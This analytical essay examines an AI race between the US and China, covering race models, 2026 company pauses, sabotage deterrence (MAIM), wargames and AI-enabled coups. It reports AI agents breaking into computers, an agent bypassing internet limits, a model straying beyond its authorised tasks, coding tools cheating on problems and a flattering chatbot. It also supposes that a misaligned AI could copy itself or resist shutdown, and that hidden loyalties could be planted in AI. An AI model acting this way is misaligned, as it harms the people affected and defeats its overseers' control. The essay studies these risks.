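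It is hard to say how decisive a race to AGI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, since developers then know how to turn effort into results. Frontier AI seems to fit that description, because companies have improved it for years by training larger networks with more computing power. But Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier with far fewer chips, which suggests that extra computing power doesn't determine who wins.

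This complicates Kreps's proposal for a faster and more transparent race. Transparency might prevent a war caused by miscalculation, but it might also show two evenly matched states that either could lose the race by being careful.

Emery-Xu and colleagues mostly model a race in which only the winner can cause a disaster. They also consider the case where the loser's precautions matter, and find that the race becomes more dangerous as those precautions matter more relative to the winner's. Safety is then partly a public good, like clean air, and each state is tempted to leave it to the other.

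### The rival just behind

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model a race in which two states gradually learn more about a dangerous technology. At each stage, a state can deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

Which state cuts corners depends on how far behind the weaker one is and how much it fears losing. A state that is far behind can't win even by taking risks, so it doesn't try. A state only slightly behind can win by cutting corners, and will do so if it thinks the leader's victory would be catastrophic. When its fear is that strong, catching up lowers the shared risk, but when enmity is only moderate, catching up raises it.

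This makes it harder to judge American controls on chip exports. Controls strong enough to leave China many years behind might persuade it not to race. Controls that left it only a few months behind could make it more willing to take risks, if Beijing thought that an American superintelligence would end China's independence. Aschenbrenner wants a large lead so that the leader has time to be careful, but that won't help if the follower deploys a dangerous system first.

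Better safety methods don't always reduce the risk. Once a powerful version of a technology becomes somewhat safer, a state that had avoided it may decide to use it, an effect that Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. Better control methods could likewise persuade a government that it is safe to build a more capable AI than it otherwise would. Joint safety research, the remedy that Rendall and colleagues prefer, could backfire in this way. But Stafford and colleagues find that safety advances are more likely to reduce the overall risk when enmity is high, because bitter rivals will use the dangerous version anyway. Joint research between Washington and Beijing would therefore probably reduce the risk.

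### Why a decisive leap leaves little time

Katzke and Futerman worry about AI progress speeding up, a case these models largely leave out. They expect a decisive advantage to come only from a sudden leap, because a superintelligence could provide one only if it could defeat every army and every other advanced AI system, even if rivals combined them against it. If progress were gradual, rivals would see the danger in time to sabotage the project.

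Methods that control one generation of AI might fail on a successor many times more capable, and a sudden jump would leave researchers little time to invent new methods. A race would make this worse by moving people and computing power from control research to capabilities research.

Race advocates reply that AI will do much of the safety research, and systems that fitted ten years of progress in capabilities into one might do the same for safety. But people would have to rely on systems they didn't yet know how to control, and checking the research could take longer than producing it. In a close race, developers would also be tempted to cut the checking. A developer with a two-year lead could slow down partway through this rapid progress, as Aschenbrenner proposes, unless the progress let a rival catch up by stealing the model.

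### Signs of corner-cutting

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI companies were already cutting corners in 2025. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a safety policy that allowed it to relax its safeguards if its competitors relaxed theirs. The companies were therefore explicitly planning for the possibility that Armstrong and colleagues had modelled.

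Brundage's main evidence is that companies have cut the time for testing models before release. They used to hold some models back for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. He accepts that companies had become better at testing, which could explain part of the change. But if it explained all of it, he argues, they should have been fixing more of the known or easily found problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively, and users reported that AI coding tools, including Anthropic's, cheated on programming problems.

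He also cites the companies' weak computer security, which could let someone who cares less about safety steal a powerful model.

All this is evidence of haste, but the failures Brundage lists were fairly mild. A company that releases a flattering chatbot can withdraw it within days and apologise, so rushing may have been a sensible commercial decision. The company might not rush in the same way if it thought a failure could be catastrophic. Brundage worries that competition will still push it to rush when the systems are much more capable and governments are using them for national security.

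### The pauses of 2026

The events of 2026 are a better test, because several companies did slow down. The earlier commitments had already weakened. In February, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the hostile leader's rule in the 2013 model, to be only as careful as its lead allows.

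Then, in a series of accidents, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. In August, after one such attack, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, used to prepare those models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped some riskier training for several weeks.

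In September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI decided to pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had also dropped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model had not reliably kept to the tasks it was authorised to do.

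These pauses contradict the strictest version of the model, in which closely matched teams take almost no precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic were close rivals, yet both slowed down. One explanation is that enmity between them is well below 1, since neither company would consider the other's success as bad as a catastrophe. They also answer to the same courts and customers, so an accident that harms an outsider can be expensive.

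But they slowed down mostly after accidents. OpenAI's two-week pause was much shorter than the six months that Aschenbrenner imagined a careful leader taking, and it covered only one kind of training. The shelved release is the best counterexample, because OpenAI based that decision on its own tests, but it came days after an accident had forced the company to stop other work. The record suggests that companies will accept delays for safety once they have seen something go wrong, but it gives little reason to think that a leader will use its lead to address dangers that have not yet appeared.

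In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published between the August and September pauses, Amodei tried to change this by proposing that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that they coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. A company can accept evaluators without slowing down much, but one that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals. Amodei's proposal that the leaders slow down together follows the logic of the race models.

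Amodei's rivals responded in different ways. According to ANI's September report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. If his account is right, at least one company that wasn't leading the race also held back.

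Governments did less. Rendall and colleagues cite a New York Times headline on President Trump's response, "Trump says a smart president is all that's needed to rein in A.I." At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord does not require anyone to slow down.

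The companies' pauses are weak evidence about how states would behave. A government could order a pause that no company would choose, and it doesn't need to earn revenue. But Washington and Beijing distrust each other far more than two companies in San Francisco do, and neither government could sue the other for an accident. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires a government that wants to use its lead to work on safety, and that the Trump administration, which talks of "global AI dominance", has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended.

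## Preventive attack, sabotage and deterrence

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China not trying to stop the United States as it approaches superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that he seems to take this for granted. But if he is right about what superintelligence could do, the Chinese government would see a rival gaining the power to disarm it, with little time left to resist. It would have a strong motive for a preventive attack, meaning one aimed at stopping a rival from gaining a future advantage.

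Katzke and Futerman base much of their case on the motive for preventive attack, starting from nuclear deterrence. The United States might win an all-out war with China, but it does not start one because it could lose a major city. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that stability depends on weapons that can survive a first strike, since neither side then gains by shooting first. Chinese strategists likewise want China and the United States to remain vulnerable to each other. A superintelligence that could disarm a nuclear power would end this mutual vulnerability. China and Russia would therefore have reason to treat an American project as a threat to their survival even before it was finished.

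Some American advocates have given China and Russia grounds for worry. In a 2024 essay, Amodei called for "robust military superiority" and hoped it would lead to an "eternal 1991", which readers in Beijing or Moscow would associate with the collapse of the Soviet Union that year.

Katzke and Futerman suggest that an attacker could remove the American lead without a full-scale war, by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons to destroy enough data centres and chip factories. The attacker would be gambling that Washington would not answer with a nuclear strike. They think non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because leaders would see them as safer.

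### How a project might avoid an attack

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if one of these conditions held:

- Its nuclear-armed rivals had not grasped what superintelligence would mean.
- It could hide how far its project had got.
- Its rivals thought they had a good enough chance of winning the race themselves.

A state racing to build superintelligence might expect its rival not to attack or sabotage the project because the rival doesn't grasp the importance of superintelligence, doesn't know about the project, or expects to win the race itself. On this argument, none of these justifies racing. A rival that doesn't grasp the importance of superintelligence isn't trying to build it, so there is no race to win. Secrecy would probably fail because the project would use huge amounts of electricity and equipment, and other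 governments would notice where the researchers had gone. A rival that expected to win would have to be close behind, and a close race would leave no time for the careful work that a large lead is supposed to allow.

Their answer about the unaware rival is too quick. A government might race because it expects its rival to recognize the importance of AGI later and wants to be far ahead by then. Aschenbrenner reasons this way. His reasoning still requires the rival to remain unaware until it is too late to attack, even though American politicians and companies talk publicly about winning the race.

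Katzke and Futerman add a dilemma about espionage. If China can steal the project's models and methods, it will keep pace and the United States will lose its lead. Even the Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union. If China can't steal them, it will have to choose between accepting defeat and attacking. Strict security would probably concentrate the project in fewer places, which makes an attack more tempting because a single strike could do more damage. It would also put off talented researchers, who may not want to work under constant surveillance.

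The dilemma leaves out partial theft, which might let a rival stay only a year behind. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to be better at using it. Attacking American laboratories would then destroy research that China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company. China's willingness to wait is plausible if the benefits of AGI spread gradually, but if a year's lead were decisive, being a year behind would be no safer than losing outright.

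### Would a government really attack?

Mueller points out that a motive is not enough to cause a war. Deterrence also has to fail, which means leaders must decide that an attack is better than their alternatives.

Whether a state attacks a rival's AGI project depends heavily on what it believes. Suppose Beijing thinks an American project has a 30% chance of leaving China at America's mercy, and that attacking it carries a 10% chance of a ruinous war, which Beijing considers equally bad. If the attack had a 50% chance of stopping the project, it would cut the total risk from 30% to 23.5%, and a government that cared only about survival would attack. If the attack had only a 20% chance of working, the total risk would rise to almost 32%, and the same government would hold back. It would also hold back if it thought the project had only a 5% chance of leaving China at America's mercy, because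 the 10% risk of war alone would be greater.

The figures are invented, but they show why Rendall and colleagues are unsure that anyone would attack. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Hacking might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power for doing something that looks harmless.

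On this point, Rendall and colleagues cite *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, and *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney.

The record of attacks on nuclear programmes gives some support to the sceptics. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials hinted at an attack in 1969, but neither country attacked.

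But states have sometimes taken enormous risks when they feared falling behind. Mueller cites Japan, which attacked a much stronger United States in 1941 because its leaders thought their position was becoming desperate. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war to prevent a change in the balance of power. They think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

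Disbelief in superintelligence therefore protects the racers from preventive attack only temporarily. That disbelief fades as the systems improve, and the people who argue most loudly that the winner will dominate the world are also weakening it.

### Taiwan

A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. China could hurt American AI companies by blockading the island or seizing its chip plants, without attacking the United States itself.

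A blockade would be a poor way to stop a sudden leap. It would cut off new chips, but those already in American data centres would keep working, so a project close to completion might still finish. A blockade makes more sense for slowing a race likely to last years. China would also gain little from captured factories unless it could keep them running, and the supply chain for advanced chips includes the Dutch company ASML and firms in the United States and South Korea.

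Mueller notes that even if China and the United States went to war over Taiwan for reasons that predate the AI race, either might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or to force concessions.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence in which states refrain from a bid for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage it. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They called the proposal mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

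A state that saw its rival making such a bid could respond with increasingly drastic steps:

1. It could spy on the project to find out how far it had got.
2. It could sabotage the project secretly, for example by having insiders or hackers tamper with the training data so that the finished model performed badly.
3. It could openly launch cyberattacks on the power stations or cooling systems that the data centres need.
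4. It could bomb the data centres.
5. It could threaten or attack other things that the rival valued.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think that the United States and China are already roughly in this position, because a very large AI project is easier to damage than to protect. Each government would only need to be able to see a dangerous project and damage it, without having to trust the other or sign a treaty. To strengthen the arrangement, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose making clear which actions would provoke sabotage. They also propose building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

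Mueller gives nearly the opposite advice. He wants the United States to deter attacks by removing weaknesses that might tempt a rival, while Hendrycks and his co-authors want the prospect of an attack to deter the AI project itself. Under MAIM, a government that buried its data centres in a mountain would seem to be preparing a bid for dominance. Mueller recognises the conflict and says that a state can't fully protect its AI industry and also leave it vulnerable to reassure its rival. Deliberate vulnerability would be hard to arrange in the United States anyway, because private companies own most of the industry and have spread it over many sites.

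### Seeing the bid in time

Deterrence requires a red line that both sides can recognise. Wildeford and Delaney contrast MAIM with nuclear deterrence, noting that a missile launch is unmistakable but a bid for superintelligence might look much like ordinary AI research. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, argued in *Refining MAIM* (April 2025) that the proposal would need changes before it met the conditions for deterrence. He wanted a clearer red line, drawn early enough for a rival to respond.

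The obvious place to draw the line, the point where AI starts building better AI without much human help, may be hard for outsiders to detect. Rendall and colleagues think this process may already have begun, since AI coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering. The human share of the work could shrink month by month without any event that an outside observer would recognise as crossing the line. Satellite images can show a new data centre, but not whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to develop the next AI system.

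Rendall and colleagues also note that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same scores and disagree about who was ahead. A government that secretly feared it was losing might attack too early, and one that trusted a reassuring score might wait too long.

Announcing a precise red line would make the threat more believable, but Mueller warns that it would also show the rival exactly how far it could safely go. A vaguer line might keep a rival further away, but leaders would find it easier to abandon. Leaders tend to dislike rigid commitments, and he says American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out their threats in the past decade.

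### Whether the threat would frighten anyone

In nuclear deterrence, a country that attacks can expect to lose its cities even if its attack succeeds. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a country that makes a failed bid for superintelligence loses some data centres and a lot of money, but it could rebuild and try again. If the prize were permanent dominance, a 50% chance of sabotage might not deter the country.

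Mueller argues that a threat to answer sabotage with more sabotage could also fail. He compares a state that is losing the race to a chess player who would gladly give up a rook to take the opponent's queen. He refers readers to a commentary on *Superintelligence Strategy* that he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). The weaker side has less AI to lose, so an exchange of attacks on data centres could work in its favour. That could make a bid for dominance riskier, as MAIM is meant to, but it could equally encourage the weaker side to attack an ordinary project that broke no understanding between the two sides.

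Secret sabotage is the option least likely to start a war, but it is also a weak deterrent. If a training run fails and its owners blame a software fault, they will try to fix the fault and run it again. They will be deterred only if they know that a rival caused the failure and can do it repeatedly. An open attack would show them this, but it would also put pressure on their government to retaliate.

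Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would be reliable enough. Mueller thinks the American AI industry is so large and varied that it would be hard to cripple without a large attack, which is the kind that American nuclear and conventional forces are best able to deter. China would therefore have to choose between small attacks that might not work and large ones that might lead to its own destruction.

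Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing mainly that MAIM does not have to be as dependable as nuclear deterrence to be better than an unrestrained race. This is a fair answer to a critic who prefers to race, because a racing state would still face its rival's hackers and missiles. It is less convincing against someone who thinks an agreement with inspections is possible.

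A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thinks deterrence would fail for another reason. If the first state to build AGI wins everything, each state is tempted to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before its rival can. Both governments may understand that the technology could destroy them and still fear the other's victory more. The writer calls this the "suicide region" and concludes that building more chips and bigger models only brings disaster closer.

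The conclusion follows only if the rival is certain to go ahead and defeat is at least as bad as extinction. MAIM is meant to give the weaker state the option of stopping the leader's project instead of trying to overtake it. But if sabotage seemed too slow or too unreliable, that state would be back in the position the Lowy Institute's writer describes.

### Making restraint worthwhile

A state will hold back only if doing so keeps it safe. Under MAIM, a government that stayed within the limits should be able to expect that nobody would sabotage its ordinary AI industry. But secret sabotage takes few resources, and a rival might do it anyway for commercial or military advantage. Every unexplained data centre failure would then look like sabotage and a breach of that assurance.

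Mueller calls the positive side of deterrence "reassure and reward", and his options include technology exchange and greater openness. Promises, like threats, can lack credibility, because a government can withdraw benefits or change its intentions. He says rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well, so that each side loses something by cheating. Openness is risky because the information that shows a rival that a project is harmless may also show it where to attack.

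His other recommendations would help whether or not MAIM worked. Governments should get better at tracing cyberattacks, since an attacker who expects to remain anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation. A leading state should also avoid exaggerating how much military power AGI will give it. That may be the easiest measure, but companies looking for investors have strong reasons to exaggerate, and their claims get more attention than the government's.

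### What happened in the simulation games

Nobody has observed two nuclear powers approach AGI, so some researchers have used role-playing games to simulate it. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 sessions of the game *Intelligence Rising* that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams played the American and Chinese governments, and two more played technology companies.

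Each turn covered two years. The teams committed to actions before they knew what the others would do, and could keep their actions secret. They spent research effort on advancing through a technology tree towards radically transformative AI, the game's most advanced level, which included AGI. A facilitator decided how their plans turned out. A team that deployed radically transformative AI rolled dice to find out whether it was safe.

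In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In the paper's example, China and the Chinese company Tencent launched a joint operation to hack into Alphabet, Google's parent company, and either halt its project or steal the technology. Players also fought with conventional forces, mostly near the end, and in a few games they used nuclear weapons. War never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave the survivors a reason to hurry.

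In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take over the chipmaker TSMC's plants. American companies suffered a serious setback, and China sometimes benefited if it could restart production. Disrupting the chip supply generally increased mistrust and slowed AI development without stopping it.

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a large research programme cheated. The facilitator took account of how much effort the teams had put into verification, so cheating was harder under a stricter agreement. Facilitators also offered almost every team that was about to deploy radically transformative AI the chance to delay because of immediate safety concerns, and no team accepted.

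These results are suggestive but weak evidence about how often such things would happen. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give few exact counts. Three facilitators, who helped design the game and co-wrote the paper, reconstructed the patterns from memory and notes, and they had completed report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worked on AI risk or were training to. At least some players in 39 of the games had expert knowledge, but knowing about AI is different from having run a government.

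The game format may also encourage recklessness, because players don't have to live with the consequences of their decisions after a session ends. The game rewards players for accumulating power, although the facilitators also defined outcomes in which everyone loses. Real companies were a little more cautious in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work.

The facilitators thought that building up cyber power was more destabilising than building up conventional forces, probably because players could do it in secret. Players also seemed to feel that hacking broke fewer rules than using troops. This is awkward for MAIM, which relies on governments having strong hacking capabilities and showing restraint in using them. The players had the capabilities but did not show restraint.

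### Would a faster race be safer?

In the opening chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps calls for a faster and more transparent race to shorten the uncertain years before AGI. She starts from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and prompt a response. The dilemma is worst when neither state can tell whether the other is preparing to attack or to defend itself. She thinks AI aggravates it because progress is hidden in private code and computers, and nobody can count it the way they can count missiles.

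Her proposal depends on other governments knowing roughly how a company's systems perform and how much computing power it has used, though they would not need to see its code. Hardware audits and measurements of electricity use could help them check this.

Kreps also expects AGI itself to calm crises. A government could use it to forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade, or how sanctions would affect the wider economy. If rivals ran similar simulations, they might develop similar expectations and make fewer mistakes. She admits that AI systems can produce false information and that leaders might trust them too much. She also acknowledges that transparency is a prisoner's dilemma too, because an open state could lose out to a secretive one.

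Her argument is strongest if governments are likely to overestimate each other's progress, because better information would then prevent a war over a threat that did not exist. But if AGI really would be decisive, the weaker state would learn from better information that it was losing and roughly how long it had left to attack. The forecasting tools would not help during the years she considers most dangerous, since they would arrive only with AGI.

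Uncertainty can also discourage attacks. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the collection, expect that a state with a temporary lead will be less likely to try anything dramatic because it will not know how large its lead is or how long it will last. A follower that can't tell how far behind it is may also have less reason to risk a war.

The contributors disagree partly because they expect AGI at different times. Writing in 2025, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a very long period of uncertainty to shorten. Mueller did not expect it before the 2030s and thought that armies and economies would then need more than a few years to absorb it. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He fears that a state could come to believe within weeks or months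 that a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, and strike first on incomplete information. Washington and Moscow, by contrast, had years to develop the ideas and contacts that made their rivalry more stable.

If Brundage is closer to the truth, the period of uncertainty will be short even if nobody tries to shorten it. Racing faster would then mostly take away the time the two governments have to set up the monitoring Kreps wants.

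### Whether deterrence can replace an agreement

Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger of attack gives both countries a reason to agree not to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the same danger could deter either country from building it even if they have no agreement. The two ideas can support each other, because a country that expected sabotage would have less to gain from breaking an agreement and attempting the sudden breakout that Aschenbrenner fears.

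An agreement would supply much of what MAIM lacks. The two governments could settle on a red line, and inspectors could look for violations that satellites and spies would miss. A state that complied would have some evidence to rebut a false accusation.

Sabotage on its own is a poor substitute for an agreement. It lets both sides keep developing AI up to a line that neither can see clearly. It also makes an agreement harder to reach, because a government that regularly catches foreign hackers in its laboratories is unlikely to invite foreign inspectors into them. Running the games led Gruetzemacher and colleagues to conclude that the best chance of a good outcome came from building trust over years and then signing treaties with strict verification. They also thought each side needed a guarantee that the other would not use advanced AI to end its independence, which a threat of sabotage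 does not provide.

### When no rival is to blame

Deterrence works on people who can call off a project because they fear the consequences, so it can't stop an AI system that has already escaped its builders. MAIM can help prevent loss of control only by discouraging a government or company from building the system.

A rival has reason to stop a reckless project even if the project's owners don't want to dominate anyone, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten every country. Something like this happened in the games, where China sometimes attacked when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. But a government that considered its safety work adequate would see such an attack as aggression, whatever reason the attacker gave.

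Rendall and colleagues think people could stop a misaligned system only before it reached superintelligence. After that, it could copy itself onto other computers or persuade people to keep it running, so bombing the data centre where it began would achieve little. A less capable system might still expect people to shut it down, and might act first to prevent them. Escalating slowly from mild sabotage is sensible when dealing with a government, but it could give such a system time to notice and prepare.

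An uncontrolled system could also start a war between governments that did not want one. The AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 were not working for any state. If similar agents got into a Chinese data centre during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing might take it for the start of an American sabotage campaign, even if Washington truthfully denied it.

Preparing for sabotage would make these problems worse. Each government would want tools that could break into the best-protected computers and stay hidden, and the most effective tools would probably be AI systems. An uncontrolled AI system would need the same abilities to escape and spread. If it did spread, some copies might be running in the rival's data centres. Only the rival's government could switch those off, and it would have to believe a warning from a country it had suspected for years of trying to break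 into the same data centres.

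## What winning would do to the winner's own political order

Katzke and Futerman argue that even if the United States built a superintelligence without provoking an attack and kept it under control, the country could still lose what it raced to protect. If the system can defeat every foreign army, the few people who command it can defeat the American army too, and neither Congress nor the courts could make them obey. An American victory might then bring the authoritarian rule that advocates of racing fear from a Chinese victory.

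The danger exists only if people keep control of the system, so it should interest readers who doubt warnings about loss of control. It also changes an example from Katzke and Futerman, in which a government builds because it prefers a 10% risk of losing control to a 20% risk from a Chinese project. Suppose the government also saw some chance that a superintelligence under its control would end American democracy, and thought this as bad as the other outcomes. If it put that chance above about 11%, building would become the greater risk, even without inspections in China.

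Katzke and Futerman draw on *Bounding Power*, a 2024 essay by Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh. The essay shares its main title with an earlier book on republican security theory by Deudney, a political scientist. "Republican" here means the tradition of restraining rulers, which runs from the Greek city-states to the American founders. Inoguchi (2008) praised the book as part of a revival of classical political theory in the study of world politics.

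According to the theory, people are insecure both in anarchy, where nobody restrains their violent neighbours, and in hierarchy, where nobody restrains their ruler. Deudney's term for the arrangement that avoids both is "negarchy", in which several centres of power restrain one another, as the American founders intended the states and the branches of government to do. In this tradition, tyranny at home is a security problem, just as invasion is. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could turn the anarchy between states into a hierarchy. Their three dangers don't include domestic power, but the same AI system could also turn the winner's own negarchy into a hierarchy.

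Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could effectively limit such power. If nobody could, they write, the best outcome might be "enlightened despotism", which the founders set out to prevent.

### Fewer people to persuade

A ruler who wants to break the constitution needs other people's help. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got in anyway and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon four months later, it said the lawmakers had been able to vote because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

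Aschenbrenner's warning about dictators with obedient robots also applies to the United States, because an American president with such robots would not have to worry about soldiers carrying out orders half-heartedly.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a plot needs 40 people, and each has a 10% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 1.5%. If AI replaces all but three of them, the chance rises to about 73%. Real plotters would choose loyal people, and frightened people tend to follow one another, so a real plot with 40 members would have better odds than 1.5%. But it would still be much harder to keep together than a plot with three.

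Tom Davidson, who studies AI and seizures of power at the research group Forethought, told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that countries have needed healthy and empowered citizens to compete with one another, and that AI that did most of the work would gradually end that need. He added that military coups have been common where people could get away with them, and that democracy has been the exception for most of history.

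Katzke and Futerman expect a state racing to AGI to run its crash programme quickly and out of public view, so the new distribution of power would already be in place by the time the public understood what the programme had built. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview by the European Center for Populism Studies, Davidson warns that democratic institutions may struggle to govern innovation that moves at machine speed.

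A constitution drafted in secret can still be good. The delegates who drafted the US Constitution met behind closed doors for about four months in 1787, but the states then debated the draft in public, and it took effect only after nine had ratified it. A secret AI project would have no equivalent of ratification unless someone set one up beforehand.

Even a country with no rival could end up with a superintelligence controlled by a few people. So the harm from racing is that it leaves less time to decide who may command the system, and for what.

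### Three routes to a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power. The first is singular loyalty, in which a head of state or a general replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. The second is secret loyalty. For example, an AI developer could build a hidden allegiance into military robots, which would pass their security tests and carry out a coup once the army deployed them. The third is exclusive access, in which a few officials or executives keep to themselves AI with superhuman skill at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, and use it to build up their power until they can take over.

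An AI's secret loyalty blurs the line between tyranny and loss of control. The engineer who planted the loyalty fully controls the system, but to the government it looks like an AI that has escaped control. The loyalty could also outlast that system, since an AI that helps train its successor could pass it on.

In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Davidson estimates a roughly 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. This is one researcher's judgement about something that has never happened. It doesn't assume that any country has won a race, so it isn't directly comparable with the 11% above.

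A mild form of exclusive access appeared in 2026, when Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early use of a model with much stronger hacking skills, so they could repair their defences before others had a similar model. This was a sensible precaution, and nobody could have staged a coup with the model, but a private company decided who could protect themselves first.

Davidson and his co-authors propose that AI developers write and enforce rules against using their systems for coups, audit the systems for secret loyalties, and share the most capable ones among several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

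The audits may be the hardest of these, because an auditor would be looking for behaviour that the system shows only in a rare situation, such as a constitutional crisis, and whoever planted it would know how the tests work.

### A project with forty staff

In a classified government project, 40 cleared scientists and officials might be able to give instructions to the most capable AI in the world, under a director who reports to the president. If the president lost an election, he and the director could decide to use the system to keep him in office. Whether anything stopped them would depend largely on how far the project had advanced.

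| Check | Before the system works | Once it gives a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's control of spending | Strong, because the project needs billions of dollars for chips and electricity | Weak, because the system already exists |
| Secret briefings for members of Congress | Moderate, because members hear what the project chooses to tell them | Weak, because Congress can't compel the project to do anything |
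| Courts | Moderate, because few people know enough to bring a case | Weak, because rulings need officials willing to enforce them |
| Staff who refuse or leak | Strong, because the project needs their skills | Weak, if the AI can do their jobs |
| The armed forces | Strong, because the president can't hold on without them | Weak, because they would lose a fight |
| The system's own refusal of unlawful orders | None, because there is no system yet | Strong, if no small group can retrain it |

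Six of the forty might be able to change how the system behaves without the other 34 noticing. Even if a court learned of the case, it would struggle to establish what had happened. A 2026 article about today's automated systems on the American Philosophical Association's blog cites the legal scholar Matej Avbelj, who considers AI one of the most significant tests of constitutionalism because of its scale, speed and opacity.

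In the short version of their argument, Katzke and Futerman point out that even if the project's controllers meant well, they would still have created something that a corrupt official, a coup or a skilled hacker could take over.

The system might make a coup possible at home without being decisive abroad. The submarines and decoys Fearon describes could keep China safe from an American superintelligence by preserving its nuclear deterrent. Nuclear weapons would not protect Congress in the same way, because no general would threaten to bomb Washington to stop a coup. The plotters would only need to be stronger than the people willing to fight them.

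Only the last row of the table improves with time. It would require a superintelligence to follow moral or constitutional principles that outrank its operators' instructions, which Katzke and Futerman compare to wanting soldiers to refuse illegal orders. This is hard to reconcile with human control, because an AI that can reject orders it judges unlawful might also reject a legitimate correction. One compromise would be a system that may decline to act but never resists being switched off, much as a soldier can refuse to shoot without starting a mutiny. But somebody has to decide who may retrain it after it refuses, and in a secret project that might again be the director.

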